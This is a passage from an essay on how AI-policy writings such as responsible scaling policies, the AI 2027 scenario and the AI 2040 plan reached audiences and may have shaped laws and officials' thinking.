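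Having its own website does not by itself explain why an essay reached a wide audience. Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* already treated collections of essays on small dedicated websites as a recognisable category in 2025, but only two of these sites are famous, and most people have never heard of the others. Dated scenarios show the same pattern. Yitzi's rival timeline has dates and a dramatic plot, but it is best known because the AI Futures Project mentioned it. Nobody keeps a list of the scenarios, microsites and angry resignation letters that found few readers, so a study of successes will always overstate the effect of their shared features.

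For an author who wants readers, the most reliable way to get press coverage is to write about the company they worked for. A long piece has the best chance of being read if it describes a concrete sequence of events with dates. Responding to every news event is probably a waste of effort. Unfortunately, these patterns favour warnings about a product or a deadline over proposals for auditing rules, whose most useful readers may be a few hundred officials and engineers.

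### An influential idea with few readers

Responsible scaling policies were never a popular subject, but, as GovAI noted, they became a foundation for safety laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws require much less than the original policies did.

Christiano had helped to refine and promote the idea, but his best-known essay on it can't have started the adoption of these policies, because he published it a month after Anthropic adopted the first one. At first, only a small number of researchers and executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to agree, and he could talk to them directly. Lawmakers could later copy working documents, which are far more useful for drafting a bill than a persuasive article. There is good evidence that the company policies influenced the laws, but Christiano's share of the credit is much less certain, because other people also developed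 the policies and most of the conversations were private.

Brundage's work on auditing may turn out to be a similar case, but the evidence that it shaped any law is still slight.

### A famous scenario without a documented decision

AI 2027 reached US Vice President JD Vance. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reports that he acknowledged reading it and said it worried him, while Antena 3 says only that he appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025. The accounts probably differ because Vance didn't give the title. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a man Douthat had interviewed, and Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027.

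No public record connects Vance's reading to any decision by the administration. Some readers of AI 2027 would welcome the administration's later dialogue with China about superintelligence, but the Hugging Face break-in and months of warnings from AI companies are at least as likely as Vance's reading to have prompted it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues said that AI 2027 wasn't a recommendation, so it's hard to say what would have counted as success. Readers could even draw the opposite lesson from the one the authors hoped for, because someone who remembers that China is close behind but forgets that the race kills everyone in the scenario may want to go faster. According to Antena 3, Vance was talking about the arms race with China when he seemed to mention AI 2027.

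AI 2040 is partly an attempt to supply the missing recommendation. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give a 5–20% chance that governments will do something like it. Astral Codex Ten presents the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's own idea would lead to as good an outcome. Kokotajlo told the Washington Post, according to tportal, that a US president will one day panic about AI. He hopes people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A when that happens.

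Authors who hope to be useful in a crisis may wait years for any sign of influence, and visitor counts won't help them predict it. A better sign would be officials working on one of the plan's components, such as equipment for verifying what a data centre is doing. Kokotajlo can also reach relevant people without a mass audience. According to Qubit, he recently spoke to about a hundred people, around 40% of whom worked at frontier AI companies. He asked how much of a lead a company would have when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Their typical answers were three months and one month. Although forty lab employees would barely register in audience figures, some of them may have to decide how much of a lead to give up.
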